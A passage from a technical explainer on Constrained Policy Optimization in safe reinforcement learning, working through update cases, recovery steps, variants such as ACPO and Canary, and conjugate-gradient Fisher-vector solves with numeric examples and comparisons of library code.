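which rearranges to λ_a < −r/c. Both candidates therefore lie on the same side of −r/c, and only one of them can be in its own range, unless they meet at the border. The inequality also makes r + λ_a c positive, so the active formula for ν does not need the maximum with zero.

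### The cases by sign

Two public libraries of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, OmniSafe (2023) and FSRL, sort updates into the same numbered cases by the signs of c and 2δ − c²/s before computing any multipliers.

| c | 2δ − c²/s | Position of the plane | Step | Case number in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Misses the trust region; every step is permitted | Unconstrained | 3 |
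| Negative | Zero or positive | Reaches the trust region; the current policy is on the permitted side | Unconstrained if r√(2δ/q) + c ≤ 0, otherwise active formula | 2 |
| Zero or positive | Zero or positive | Reaches the trust region; the current policy is on the plane or beyond it | Same test as in the row above | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | Misses the trust region; no step is permitted | Recovery step | 0 |

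The test on 2δ − c²/s has to come before the square root in λ_a, because the root has no real value when the plane misses the trust region. If 2δ − c²/s is zero, the plane touches the ellipsoid at one point, x₀. In that case, if c is negative, every step in the trust region is still permitted and the unconstrained step is correct, but if c is positive, x₀ is the only permitted step.

In case 1 of OmniSafe's code, the condition 2δ − c²/s ≥ 0 means that the plane reaches the trust region, and the program then computes both multipliers. The comment beside the condition wrongly describes the entire trust region as infeasible.

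### Three values of c in the running example

In the running example q = 2 and r = s = 1, and the unconstrained step (0.1, 0.05) has λ = 10.

| c | 2δ − c²/s | λ | ν | Step x | bᵀx + c | ½xᵀHx | Gain gᵀx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.02 | 10 | 0 | (0.1, 0.05) | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| −0.12 | 0.0056 | 10 | 0 | (0.1, 0.05) | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| −0.05 | 0.0175 | 7.56 | 0.622 | (0.05, 0.0661) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.182 |

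**c = −0.2.** No step in the trust region can raise the cost by more than 0.141, which is less than the 0.2 of room below the limit, so the program can drop the cost limit without using g. The unconstrained step leaves 0.1 of that room unused.

**When c = −0.12,** the plane cuts the trust region, but the unconstrained step stays within the limit. In Theorem 2, the ranges meet at λ = 1/0.12 ≈ 8.33. The active candidate, √(1/0.0056) ≈ 13.4, is outside its range, and moving it back to 8.33 gives D = −0.2033. The inactive candidate, 10, is inside its range and gives the larger value, D = −0.2, so the solution is λ = 10.

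Applying the active formula here would give ν = −0.60 and the step (0.12, 0.037), which raises the predicted cost to its limit and has a lower predicted gain, 0.195. Replacing the negative ν with zero while keeping λ = 13.4 is worse still, because the step shrinks to (0.075, 0.037), which uses little more than half of the KL allowance and has a predicted gain of 0.15.

**c = −0.05.** The unconstrained step exceeds the limit, so the active formula applies. It reproduces the dual solution from the previous section:

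> λ = √(1/0.0175) ≈ 7.56
>
> ν = 1 − 0.05 × 7.56 ≈ 0.622
>
> x = (0.05, 0) + (0, ½)/7.56 ≈ (0.05, 0.0661)

The step meets both the KL limit and the cost limit with equality. It raises cost half as much as the unconstrained step does, but its predicted gain is only about 9 per cent lower, because it uses the freed KL allowance to change the second parameter further, which does not affect cost. Halving the unconstrained step would also meet the cost limit, but the predicted gain would be only 0.1.

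The solution switches formulas at c = −0.1, where the unconstrained step lands exactly on the limit. There λ_a and λ_b are both 10 and the active formula gives ν = 0, so the step does not jump at the switch.

A step that passes these checks solves the linearised problem, but the true cost can still exceed the limit if c or b is wrong. Dai and colleagues kept essentially the same closed form but estimated its inputs differently. Safety benchmarks commonly add up undiscounted costs over a run of fixed length, whereas CPO's estimate assumes discounted costs over an infinite one. In a simple test, the resulting error in the predicted change of cost was larger than the change itself. Their method, CGPO, obtains the gradients by differentiating through the simulator. During the part of training when the cost was close to the limit, 14 per cent of CGPO's updates on a simulated reaching arm violated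 the limit, against 31 per cent of CPO's. On a four-legged robot, the figures were 6 and 25 per cent. CGPO also adjusts the size of the trust region as it trains, so better inputs may not explain the whole difference. It needs a differentiable simulator or a differentiable learned model of one.

### Zero and nearly zero denominators

**The policy is exactly at its limit (c = 0).** Here ν does not depend on λ. It is r/s if r is positive and zero otherwise. When r is positive, x₀ is the current policy and the whole step goes along u, with λ = √((q − r²/s)/(2δ)). In the example this is the step (0, 0.0707) found earlier. The problem is not singular, but a program that follows Theorem 2 literally divides by c when it computes the border between the two ranges. OmniSafe adds 10⁻⁸ to c to avoid dividing by zero, but the shorter rule doesn't need this because it never divides by c.

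**The cost gradient is nearly zero.** If no recorded step incurred any cost, as when the robot on Circle never leaves its strip, b should be zero and c is minus the limit. Then s is zero, and both r/s and c²/s are undefined. If c < 0, the unconstrained step is correct, because changing the parameters does not affect the linearised cost. OmniSafe takes this step when c is negative and bᵀb is at most 10⁻⁶, and FSRL does the same with a threshold of 10⁻⁸. These thresholds test bᵀb, but s = bᵀH⁻¹b determines how much the cost can change, and s can be large even when b is small if H is nearly singular. Damping limits this risk. By default, FSRL adds 0.1 times the identity to H, so s is at most ten times bᵀb. At FSRL's threshold and δ = 0.01, the largest predicted change in cost is below 0.00005. If b is zero and c is positive, the update problem is infeasible, and b gives no direction for the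 recovery step.

**The reward gradient is parallel to the cost gradient.** Suppose first that g = −kb with k > 0, so that raising reward lowers cost. The unconstrained step then also lowers cost the most of any step in the trust region. It therefore meets the limit whenever any such step does, and the active formula is never needed.

If g = kb with k > 0, reward and cost rise together, so u = 0 and q − r²/s = 0. When the unconstrained step exceeds the limit, the active formula gives λ = 0 and the step contains 0/0. This is the exception from the previous section, where the dual's solution does not determine the step. Every permitted point on the plane has the same predicted gain, −kc. For example, with g = (1, 0) and c = −0.05, all steps (0.05, x₂) with x₂ between −0.066 and 0.066 have a gain of 0.05. Of these, x₀ = (0.05, 0) is the sensible choice because it changes the policy least, using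 an eighth of the KL allowance.

Gradients estimated from data are rarely exactly parallel, and the nearly parallel case is more troublesome because the formula returns a step without any warning. Let g = (1, 0.02) with c = −0.05. Then u = (0, 0.005) and λ ≈ 0.076, and the step is (0.05, 0.0661), the same as for g = (1, 2). The formula scales u to reach the edge of the disc, however short u is. Sampling error could easily change the small component of g from 0.02 to −0.02, which would reverse the second part of the step. That part uses seven eighths of the KL allowance but contributes only 0.0013 to the predicted gain.

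When the gradients are nearly parallel, approximate solutions y ≈ H⁻¹g and p ≈ H⁻¹b can also make q − r²/s negative, and the square root then fails. FSRL computes q, r and s as yᵀHy, yᵀHp and pᵀHp. With these values, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality keeps q − r²/s from being negative however inaccurate y and p are, provided that H is positive definite and rounding is negligible. OmniSafe uses gᵀp for r and bᵀp for s, so the inequality is guaranteed only if the solutions are exact.

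## When the current policy already exceeds the cost limit

A CPO update can leave the policy above its cost limit because the linear predictions behind each step are approximate and the data contain sampling error. The initial policy may also exceed the limit, since a network with random weights may not satisfy it. In both cases c is positive. The next update depends on whether one step inside the trust region can bring the predicted cost down to the limit.

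### Violations that one update can repair

A step in the trust region can lower the linearised cost by at most √(2δs), which is 0.141 in the running example. If c ≤ √(2δs), or equivalently c²/s ≤ 2δ, the update problem has a solution, and CPO computes it with the closed form from the previous section.

The step is x₀ + u/λ_a unless the unconstrained step already corrects the violation, which can happen only if r is negative. The first term, x₀ = −(c/s)H⁻¹b, brings the cost back to the limit, and the second, u/λ_a, uses the rest of the KL allowance to increase reward.

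A repairing step can therefore raise reward as well. With c = 0.05, x₀ needs only an eighth of the KL allowance, and the whole step has a predicted gain of 0.082. As c grows, x₀ gives up more reward and leaves less of the allowance to earn it back. Setting the predicted gain to zero shows that, for positive r, the step raises reward as long as

> c² < 2δ(s − r²/q)

In the example this means c < 0.1. If r is zero or negative, a repairing step never lowers the predicted reward.

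| c before the step | Step x | Predicted c after the step | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (−0.05, 0.0661) | 0 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.14 | (−0.14, 0.01) | 0 | −0.12 |
| 0.2 | (−0.141, 0) | 0.059 | −0.141 |

In the last row, c is above 0.141 and the update problem is infeasible. The step there comes from a different formula.

### The recovery step

When no permitted step reaches the limit, Achiam and colleagues drop the reward from the problem and lower the cost as far as the trust region allows:

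> minimise bᵀx subject to ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

This is TRPO's problem with −b in place of g. Making the same substitution in TRPO's solution, which turns q into s, gives the *recovery step*:

> x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b

No step within the KL bound lowers the linearised cost more than the recovery step. Since bᵀx = (H⁻¹b)ᵀHx, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |bᵀx| ≤ √s √(xᵀHx), and the KL bound keeps √(xᵀHx) at or below √(2δ). The recovery step attains the resulting maximum, so it lowers the linearised cost by √(2δs).

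The same step also follows from the ordinary solution. Suppose c rises towards √(2δs), so that c²/s approaches 2δ. The plane bᵀx + c = 0 then moves towards the edge of the ellipsoid, and the permitted region shrinks to a single point. In the formula

> λ_a = √((q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s))

the denominator goes to zero while the numerator stays fixed, so λ_a grows without bound (unless g and b are parallel, in which case u is zero anyway). The reward part u/λ_a vanishes. What remains is x₀, and with c = √(2δs) it becomes

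> x₀ = −(√(2δs)/s) H⁻¹b = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b

The multipliers give the same result. Both ν and λ go to infinity, but their ratio ν/λ = (r/λ + c)/s tends to c/s, so in the step H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ the term with g disappears and the term with b tends to x₀. CPO's recovery step is thus the step that an infinite penalty on cost would produce, and Achiam and colleagues justify it by this limit. Because the two formulas agree at the border, a small error in c there does not make the step jump. The step still changes rapidly near the border, with its second component falling from 0.028 at c = 0.13 to zero by c = 0.141.

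The appendix of the 2017 paper gives x₀, the nearest point of the plane, as cH⁻¹b/s, but it should be −cH⁻¹b/s. The error doesn't affect the feasibility test, which uses only the squared length c²/s, but using the printed vector as a step would raise the cost.

In the running example with c = 0.2, the recovery step is (−0.141, 0), which lowers the predicted violation to 0.059. If g, b and H stay the same, the next update problem is feasible. Its solution is about (−0.059, 0.064), which removes the remaining violation and has a predicted reward gain of 0.07. Larger violations need more recovery steps, each lowering the predicted cost by √(2δs). A violation of 1 would take seven recovery steps and then one ordinary update.

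The predicted cost is still above the limit after the first step from 0.2, so the check after a recovery step cannot require the cost to meet the limit. When several costs are above their limits, the formula also does not specify which of them to lower.

### What recovery costs in reward

The recovery step does not depend on the reward gradient g, so the predicted change in reward, −r√(2δ/s), can be positive or negative. In the example it is −0.141, while the best gain in the trust region is 0.2. If g and b pointed in the same direction, the recovery step would be the exact reverse of the unconstrained step and would lose as much reward as any step in the trust region can.

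Much of this lost reward reduces the cost only slightly. The ellipse is nearly vertical at its left end, so a step slightly short of the extreme point allows a large move in the second parameter. The step (−0.13, 0.028) lowers the cost by 0.13, 8 per cent less than the extreme point's 0.141, but loses only 0.074 of reward, about half as much. It leaves a violation of 0.07, which the next update can still repair.

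Over two updates the difference is larger. CPO's recovery step and the ordinary update after it bring the cost from 0.2 above the limit down to the limit, at a predicted net loss of 0.071 in reward. Taking the step (−0.1, 0.05) twice also reaches the limit in two updates and loses no reward. However, this plan assumes that the first step doesn't change the gradients, and it leaves the cost 0.1 above the limit after that step, compared with 0.059 under CPO. For a robot that might injure someone, CPO's faster initial reduction may well justify the lost reward.

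### Stalling and switching back and forth

The recovery step always has the full length the KL bound allows, however small b is. Near a policy with the lowest cost the network can achieve, the true b is close to zero, so sampling error can determine the step's direction. Suppose the true cost gradient in the example is (0.001, 0) and the estimate is (0.001, 0.002). The recovery step is then (−0.1, −0.05), which is the worst step for reward in the trust region and lowers the true cost by only 0.0001. If the limit is lower than any cost the network can achieve, CPO will keep taking such steps indefinitely. Training can also stall when the line search rejects every length of the proposed step, leaving the policy unchanged.

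Multiplying b by a positive constant, by contrast, does not change the recovery step, because the constant cancels between H⁻¹b and √s, but it does change the test for whether CPO needs that step. An estimate of b twice too large doubles √(2δs), so with c = 0.2 the test would indicate that one ordinary update can repair the violation. CPO would then take the step (−0.1, 0.05), which is predicted to reach the limit but would leave the true linearised cost 0.1 above it. Achiam and colleagues met a related problem with their ant and humanoid robots. One setting of the method that estimates cost advantages made the cost gradient much too large, and CPO took unsafe steps, so they changed the setting for those robots. An estimate that is too small triggers recovery when an ordinary update would do.

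CPO can also alternate between ordinary and recovery updates. When the cost limit is active, an ordinary update puts the predicted cost exactly at the limit, so even a small error can put the policy above it. The next ordinary update corrects an overshoot of up to √(2δs). Only a larger overshoot triggers recovery, and in the example that would require an error as large as the greatest predicted cost change possible in one step. Noise in c also makes recovery more likely. For the humanoid on Circle, Achiam and colleagues collected 50,000 steps per update in runs of up to 1,000 steps, so the estimate of c might rest on as few as fifty runs.

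*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses two thresholds to prevent frequent switching between recovery and ordinary updates. Recovery updates start as soon as the policy violates the cost limit and continue until the cost falls below a second, lower threshold, which gives ordinary updates some room before the next violation.

Their recovery update also takes reward into account. If some step within the trust region reaches the cost limit without lowering reward, the method lowers cost as far as it can without losing reward. If no such step exists, it looks for the step that reaches the limit with the least loss of reward. Xuan and colleagues apply this rule to the probabilities of the recorded actions and then fit the network to the result, but it also applies easily to the running example. With c = 0.05, the rule gives the step (−0.1, 0.05), which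 takes the cost 0.05 below the limit with no predicted change in reward. CPO would stop at the limit, with a predicted reward gain of 0.082. With c between 0.1 and 0.141, the rule gives the same step as CPO.

Xuan and colleagues tested their method with and without recovery on the point robot's Circle task. The policy met the cost limit with recovery, but without it the policy earned more reward and its cost reached 15, far above the limit. This is direct evidence that a first-order method can need a recovery procedure, though it covers only one task. It is weaker evidence about CPO's recovery step, which starts later and has a different objective. The experiments in the 2017 paper vary the cost signal and compare CPO with penalty methods, but none tests CPO without its recovery step.

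### A recovery step that includes the reward gradient

*ACPO* (2023) adapts CPO to limits on the long-run average cost per step. A discounted total gives little weight to costs far in the future, so it can favour policies that are safe only in the short term. With an average there is no factor 1/(1−γ) in the surrogates, but the approximated update problem has the same form as CPO's. Its recovery step differs. In a later version of the work, Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, gives this formula, written here with b for the cost gradient:

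> x = −√(2δ) · [t · H⁻¹b/√s + (1−t) · H⁻¹g/√q], with t between 0 and 1

Each fraction has length 1 in the norm defined by H, so a weighted average of the two is never longer than 1 and the step stays inside the trust region. At t = 1 the formula reduces to CPO's recovery step. The stated reason for including g is to keep the new policy's reward close to the current policy's during recovery.

The minus sign in front of the bracket works against that aim because it applies to both terms, so the second term moves the policy in the direction that lowers reward fastest. For any t below 1, the printed step lowers the linearised cost less than CPO's recovery step and also does worse on reward, unless g and b are parallel. Both results follow from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With a plus sign on the reward term, the step would give up some cost reduction for better reward, as intended. The table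 compares the versions in the running example.

| Recovery step | x | Predicted change in cost | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 (CPO) | (−0.141, 0) | −0.141 | −0.141 |
| t = 0.75, as printed | (−0.131, −0.013) | −0.131 | −0.156 |
| t = 0.75, plus sign on the reward term | (−0.081, 0.013) | −0.081 | −0.056 |
| The same direction, lengthened to the KL bound | (−0.135, 0.021) | −0.135 | −0.093 |

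The version with the plus sign uses only 36 per cent of the KL bound because its two terms partly cancel. If its step is lengthened to the bound, it lowers the cost almost as much as CPO's step and loses a third less reward. It also needs a lower limit on t, because in the example any t below 0.41 would raise the cost.

But the sign may be deliberate. Agnihotri describes t = 0 as lowering the average reward, and argues that this is bound to reduce the violation in the environments tested. That is plausible on Circle, because a robot that runs fewer full laps spends less time outside the strip. A reliable estimate of g might then usefully replace a poor estimate of b. But this reason differs from keeping reward high, and it fails wherever the policy can earn reward without incurring cost.

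The experiments do not establish which value of t is best. Agnihotri reports that t = 0.75 and t = 1 performed best across all tasks, but also that CPO's rule, t = 1, did not give the best performance. At most, the results suggest giving the cost gradient most of the weight.

### Three tiers for a limit on rare, expensive runs

Instead of the expected cost, Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a value ℓ. That probability must be at most ε, for which they use 0.02 in their main experiments. Their method, Canary, replaces this requirement with a stricter one that is easier to estimate. Let μ be the mean cost of a run and σ² its variance. Cantelli's inequality says that the cost exceeds its mean by k or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + k²). Setting k = ℓ − μ and requiring this bound to be at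 most ε gives

> B = (1/ε − 1)σ² − (ℓ − μ)² ≤ 0

With ε = 0.02, the mean cost has to be at least seven standard deviations below ℓ.

Because B contains the square of ℓ − μ, a mean seven standard deviations above ℓ satisfies the inequality, even though almost every run would exceed the limit. Canary therefore needs a second constraint, μ ≤ ℓ, and the order in which it repairs the two constraints matters. It first computes the lowest mean cost that a step in the trust region can reach. For the linearised problem, this is μ − √(2δ·b_μᵀH⁻¹b_μ), where b_μ is the gradient of the mean cost. It then computes the lowest value of B among the steps that bring the mean to ℓ or below. Canary uses these two values to choose the update.

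| Tier | Condition | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Mean restoration | No step brings the mean down to ℓ | Minimise the mean cost, which is CPO's recovery step |
| Cantelli restoration | The mean can reach ℓ, but no such step brings B down to 0 | Minimise B while keeping the mean at or below ℓ |
| Ordinary update | Some step meets both constraints | Maximise reward subject to both constraints |

Cantelli restoration has a linear objective, one linear constraint and the KL bound, so the closed form for a single cost limit solves it, with minus the gradient of B in place of g. Suppose the mean is 0.05 above ℓ, B is 0.1, b_μ is (1, 0) and the gradient of B is (−1, −2), with H and δ as in the running example. Minimising B alone would give the step (0.1, 0.05), which lowers the predicted B below zero, to −0.1, but triples the violation of the mean limit to 0.15. Keeping the mean constraint gives the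 step (−0.05, 0.0661), which brings the predicted mean down to ℓ and lowers B to 0.018, leaving the rest for a later update.

The trust region always includes the current policy, so an exact minimiser in mean restoration cannot have a higher surrogate cost. Tangri and Calliess conclude that the true mean can rise by at most the surrogate's worst-case error, and the same reasoning applies to an exact version of CPO's recovery update. As in CPO's own bound, that error grows without limit as the discount factor for costs approaches 1. The experiments used a factor of exactly 1, so this guarantee provides no protection there.

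In those experiments, 82 of 90 training runs across three tasks settled at a violation probability below ε. The comparison is between complete methods, so it does not isolate the effect of the tiers. The results do suggest that updates often start from a violating policy. On two of the tasks, a walking robot with a limited battery and a point robot avoiding hazards, the average value of B over the second half of training was above zero in every run, so on average those runs did not satisfy the constraint that Canary's updates were meant to enforce. All the runs with the walking robot and 87 per cent of those with the point robot still met the probability limit, because Cantelli's inequality is conservative.

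## Multiplying by the inverse Fisher matrix without building it

Every step so far, ordinary or recovery, depends on H⁻¹g or H⁻¹b. In the running example H is diagonal, so computing each of these vectors takes two divisions. The humanoid's network has 9,012 parameters, so H would fill 325 megabytes in single precision, and factorising it would take about n³/3 operations, or 2.4 × 10¹¹.

A modern computer can store and factorise the Fisher matrix H for a small network, but the memory required grows with the square of the number of parameters and the factorisation time grows with the cube. H would take up 4.5 gigabytes for the 33,500-parameter network that Schulman and colleagues trained to play Atari games, and 4 terabytes for a network with a million parameters. CPO and TRPO avoid building H by using a method that only needs to multiply it by a vector, a few dozen times per update.

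### Differentiating the KL divergence twice

Let K(θ) be the average KL divergence between the current policy, held fixed, and the policy with parameters θ. To multiply H by a vector v, a program takes three steps:

1. Compute the gradient ∇K(θ) and keep the record of the operations that produced it.
2. Take the dot product ∇K(θ)ᵀv, which is a single number that depends on θ.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to θ.

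The gradient of the dot product of ∇K and v has Σⱼ (∂²K/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ)vⱼ as its component i, which is component i of Hv. In the running example, K is ½(x₁² + 4x₂²), with gradient (x₁, 4x₂). For v = (1, 2), the dot product is x₁ + 8x₂, and its gradient is (1, 8). Multiplying H by v directly gives the same vector. The code of garage, a reinforcement learning library, cites a 1994 paper by Barak Pearlmutter as the source of this method.

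Two mistakes make the Fisher product zero. The first is to keep only the value of the dot product in step 2, rather than the expression that depends on θ. That value is zero because ∇K is zero at the current policy, and the derivative of a constant is also zero. The second is to let both policies in K vary with θ. The divergence of a policy from itself is zero for every θ, so all its derivatives are zero too. FSRL avoids this second mistake by storing the old policy's means and standard deviations as constants.

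The result equals the Fisher matrix times v only at the policy that produced those constants. FSRL can make several updates from one batch of data, and after the first update the network no longer matches the stored policy. The product then uses the second-derivative matrix of K at a point where the slope of K is no longer zero, and that matrix need not be positive semidefinite. This may explain the code comment that q is sometimes negative.

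Schulman and colleagues describe a second way to compute the product. The network turns a state into the parameters of an action distribution, such as means and standard deviations. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of these outputs with respect to θ, and M the distribution's Fisher matrix with respect to its own parameters. For each state, the product is JᵀMJv. Automatic differentiation software can multiply by J and by Jᵀ, and M has a simple formula for common distributions. In the running example, J is the identity and M contains the inverse variances, 1 and 4. This method is slightly faster because it skips the second derivatives of the network's outputs, which cancel at the current policy, but it takes more work to program.

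Both methods average over all the actions the policy might take in each recorded state. A program could instead average (∇log π)(∇log π)ᵀ over only the recorded actions. In Schulman and colleagues' locomotion experiments, the policy improved at a similar rate either way. However, the sampled version requires storing either one dense matrix or a separate gradient for each recorded action.

### Conjugate gradients, line by line

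Finding y = H⁻¹g means solving the linear system Hy = g. The solution is also the lowest point of the bowl ½yᵀHy − gᵀy, because the gradient of that function is Hy − g. The *conjugate gradient* method walks down the bowl along a series of directions, any two of which satisfy vᵢᵀHvⱼ = 0. Thanks to this property, a move along a new direction never spoils the progress along earlier ones. Let e = g − Hy be the *residual*, the part of g that the current y fails to reproduce. (Most textbooks call it r, but here r is gᵀH⁻¹b.)

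1. Start with y = 0, e = g and v = g.
2. Compute z = Hv with one Fisher-vector product.
3. Set α = eᵀe / vᵀz, the distance to the lowest point along v.
4. Replace y by y + αv.
5. Replace e by e − αz, keeping the old value of eᵀe.
6. Stop if eᵀe is below the tolerance or the iteration limit has been reached.
7. Set β to the new eᵀe divided by the old one, replace v by e + βv, and return to line 2.

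The program holds four vectors, y, e, v and z, which for the humanoid come to about 36,000 numbers. With g = (1, 2), the running example takes two iterations:

| | First iteration | Second iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Direction v | (1, 2) | (0.830, −0.104) |
| z = Hv | (1, 8) | (0.830, −0.415) |
| α | 5/17 ≈ 0.294 | 0.85 |
| y | (0.294, 0.588) | (1, 0.5) |
| Residual e | (0.706, −0.353) | (0, 0) |
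| eᵀe | 0.623 | 0 |

The second iterate is exactly H⁻¹g. With n parameters, the method needs at most n iterations in exact arithmetic. The proof in *5.1 Linear conjugate gradient method* relies on the fact that n conjugate directions are linearly independent and therefore span the whole space. This bound does not help for the humanoid, because 9,012 products would be enough to build H column by column. The method is practical only because a program can stop much earlier. Schulman and colleagues used 10 iterations and found that more did not make the policy improve faster.

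With one cost limit, an update needs two solves. At 10 iterations per solve, OmniSafe computes up to 21 products: up to 20 for the solves and one for q = yᵀHy. FSRL computes up to 22, because it also multiplies H by the solution for b. A product takes about as much computation as a gradient, so without further reductions, these products would take most of the update's computing time.

### Stopping too early

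If the program stops after one iteration, y is (0.294, 0.588), which points along the plain gradient g, and gᵀy gives q ≈ 1.47 instead of 2. Stopping early always makes this estimate too low. After each iteration, y is the lowest point of the bowl within the span of the directions used so far. At that point yᵀHy = gᵀy, so the bowl's height is −½gᵀy. Adding another direction can only lower this height, so gᵀy rises towards q. Stopping early also makes the estimate of s too low, but the estimate of r can be too high or too low.

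An inaccurate solve does little damage to an unconstrained step. It loses some reward but cannot break the quadratic KL bound, because the program multiplies y by √(2δ/yᵀHy), and the resulting step x satisfies ½xᵀHx = δ for any y. In the example, the step becomes the plain-gradient step, (0.034, 0.069), which gains 0.171 instead of 0.2.

When the cost limit is active, the outcome depends on how the program computes r. Let p be the computed solution of Hp = b. In the example, p = (1, 0) is exact after one iteration because b is an eigenvector of H. OmniSafe computes r as gᵀp, which gives 1. FSRL uses yᵀHp, which gives 0.294 when y comes from a single iteration. The table shows the results of substituting each value into the correct closed form for c = −0.05.

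| | q | r | s | Step x | Change in cost bᵀx | ½xᵀHx | Gain gᵀx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact y | 2 | 1 | 1 | (0.05, 0.0661) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.182 |
| One iteration, r = gᵀp | 1.47 | 1 | 1 | (−0.086, 0.113) | −0.086 | 0.029 | 0.141 |
| One iteration, r = yᵀHp | 1.47 | 0.294 | 1 | (0.034, 0.069) | 0.034 | 0.01 | 0.171 |

In the second row, r is correct but the step is worse, because the closed form assumes that q, r and s come from the same two vectors y and p. Here r comes from the exact H⁻¹g and q from the truncated one. The step uses almost three times the KL allowance and lowers the cost when it could have raised it. In the third row, all three numbers come from the y and p the program actually has. The closed form then exactly solves a slightly different update problem, with Hy in place of g and Hp in place of b. Its steps always satisfy the quadratic KL bound.

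### A misplaced cost boundary

Replacing g by Hy changes only the objective, but replacing b by Hp moves the plane between permitted and forbidden steps. A two-dimensional example of this needs a cost gradient for which one iteration does not give the exact solution, so we use b = (1, 1) instead of the usual (1, 0). We also assume that y is exact and c = −0.05.

| | Exact p | p after one iteration |
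|---|---|---|
| p | (1, 0.25) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| r | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| s | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| Step x | (−0.02, 0.07) | (0.141, −0.004) |
| ½xᵀHx | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Change in cost bᵀx | 0.05 | 0.137 |
| Gain gᵀx | 0.12 | 0.133 |

The step in the last column looks correct when checked with the program's own values. It uses exactly the full KL allowance, and the predicted change in cost is 0.05 when Hp = (0.4, 1.6) is used as the cost gradient. The real gradient gives a change of 0.137, so the policy would exceed its cost limit by 0.087 even if the linear approximation were perfect.

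The program enforces (Hp)ᵀx + c ≤ 0, so this error can push the true linearised cost above its limit by at most (b − Hp)ᵀx, the dot product of the cost solve's residual and the step. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(2δ(s − ŝ)), where ŝ is the estimate of s from the truncated solve. In the example the bound is 0.095. The exact s is unavailable, but the program can compute c + bᵀx for the finished step with a single dot product. If the result is clearly positive when the closed form should give zero or less, the cost solve needs more iterations.

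The program also uses the estimate ŝ to test whether the plane reaches the trust region. The greatest possible change in the linearised cost, √(2δs), is 0.158 with the exact s and 0.126 with the estimate. Using the estimate, the program would take a recovery step when c = 0.14, although an ordinary update could repair the violation. When c = −0.13, it would treat every step in the trust region as within the cost limit and take the unconstrained step (0.1, 0.05), which raises the cost by 0.15 and exceeds the limit by 0.02.

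Recovery steps are less sensitive. The step −√(2δ/ŝ)p satisfies the KL bound and lowers the linearised cost by exactly the predicted amount, √(2δŝ). The only loss is a smaller reduction, here 0.126 instead of 0.158.

### Damping, subsampling and stopping rules

Damping replaces H with H + ηI for a small positive η. In code, the program only has to return Hv + ηv from each product instead of Hv. The solve then divides by h + η instead of h along a direction with curvature h. With η = 0.1, the multiplier for a direction with h = 4 falls only from 0.25 to about 0.24, while the multiplier for one with h = 0.001 falls from 1,000 to about 10. Damping therefore limits the parameter changes that seem to have almost no effect on behaviour, which sampling error in H could otherwise make enormous.

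Damping also speeds up the solve. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature after damping. After k iterations, the error in the H norm is at most 2((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ᵏ times its initial size. If the largest curvature is 10 and the smallest is zero, damping of 0.1 makes κ about 100, and at most 27 per cent of the error remains after ten iterations. With damping of 0.00001, κ is about a million, and the bound doesn't guarantee any reduction after ten iterations. The bound is a worst case, and the method converges much faster when the curvatures fall into a few tight groups.

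The common settings vary far less in the number of iterations than in the damping. An older version of Tensorforce, another reinforcement learning library, had a default between those of garage and FSRL. The last row gives the settings that araffin published in *trpo-HalfCheetah-v3 / config.yml* for a TRPO run with a simulated running robot.

| Source | Iteration limit | Damping η |
|---|---|---|
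| Schulman and colleagues | 10 | None mentioned |
| garage | 10 | 0.00001 |
| Tensorforce | 10 | 0.001 |
| FSRL | 10 | 0.1 |
| araffin | 25 | 0.1 |

Tianshou, the library on which FSRL builds, also fixed the damping at 0.1 in an older version, for numerical stability.

The solve can end before the iteration limit if the squared residual eᵀe falls below a threshold, which is 10⁻⁸ in FSRL and 10⁻¹⁰ in garage. Both thresholds are absolute, so the accuracy depends on the scale of the gradient. FSRL solves for b only if bᵀb exceeds 10⁻⁸. If bᵀb is only twice that, the solve may stop when the squared residual has halved. Leaving the factor 1/(1−γ) out of a gradient can also reduce the accuracy. At γ = 0.995, this makes eᵀe 40,000 times smaller, so the same threshold allows a residual 200 times larger relative to the gradient.

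To save time, a program can estimate H from part of the data. Schulman and colleagues estimate that with ten iterations, the products would take more than 90 per cent of the computation. They therefore used only a tenth of the data for H, which reduced the computation for all the products to about that of one gradient. They reason that H only measures distance, so a rougher estimate does little harm to the final step. OmniSafe has a similar setting that uses every k-th recorded state in the products but all of them in the gradients.

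H can be inverted without damping only if it is estimated from enough states. With ten action means, each state adds at most ten to the rank of the humanoid's H, so with fewer than about 900 states H would be singular and the system would be solvable only with damping. A tenth of the humanoid's batch is 5,000 states, which is enough by this count, although similar states add little new information.

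In CPO, truncating the solve misplaces the cost boundary, but damping or subsampling H does not. Damping and subsampling change the matrix but leave b the same, so if the solve is accurate for the changed matrix, the active formula still puts the step exactly on the plane bᵀx + c = 0. In the running example with c = −0.05, damping of 0.1 changes the step from (0.05, 0.0661) to (0.05, 0.0649), which uses 97 per cent of the KL allowance and still meets the cost limit exactly. A subsampled H can make the step too long or too short in KL divergence, or trigger recovery at the wrong value of c. If computing time is short, it is therefore safer for the cost limit to use fewer states in each product than to run fewer iterations on b.

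### Evidence from constrained training

Safe RL Team's *Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO)*, an informal write-up, tested four iteration limits between 10 and 100 on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 units. The residuals were drastically smaller at 50 iterations and above. At 10 and 20, the team's upper bound on the relative error of the solution was sometimes far above 1, so the bound could not rule out a useless answer. Reward looked much the same at all four settings, but the cost was perhaps a little steadier with more iterations.

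That pattern fits the analysis above, in which a poor solve for g loses a little reward and a poor solve for b misplaces the limit. The support is weak, though, because the difference in cost was slight, training on the landing task broke down after about 100 updates for reasons the team could not find, and the team asks for more experiments.

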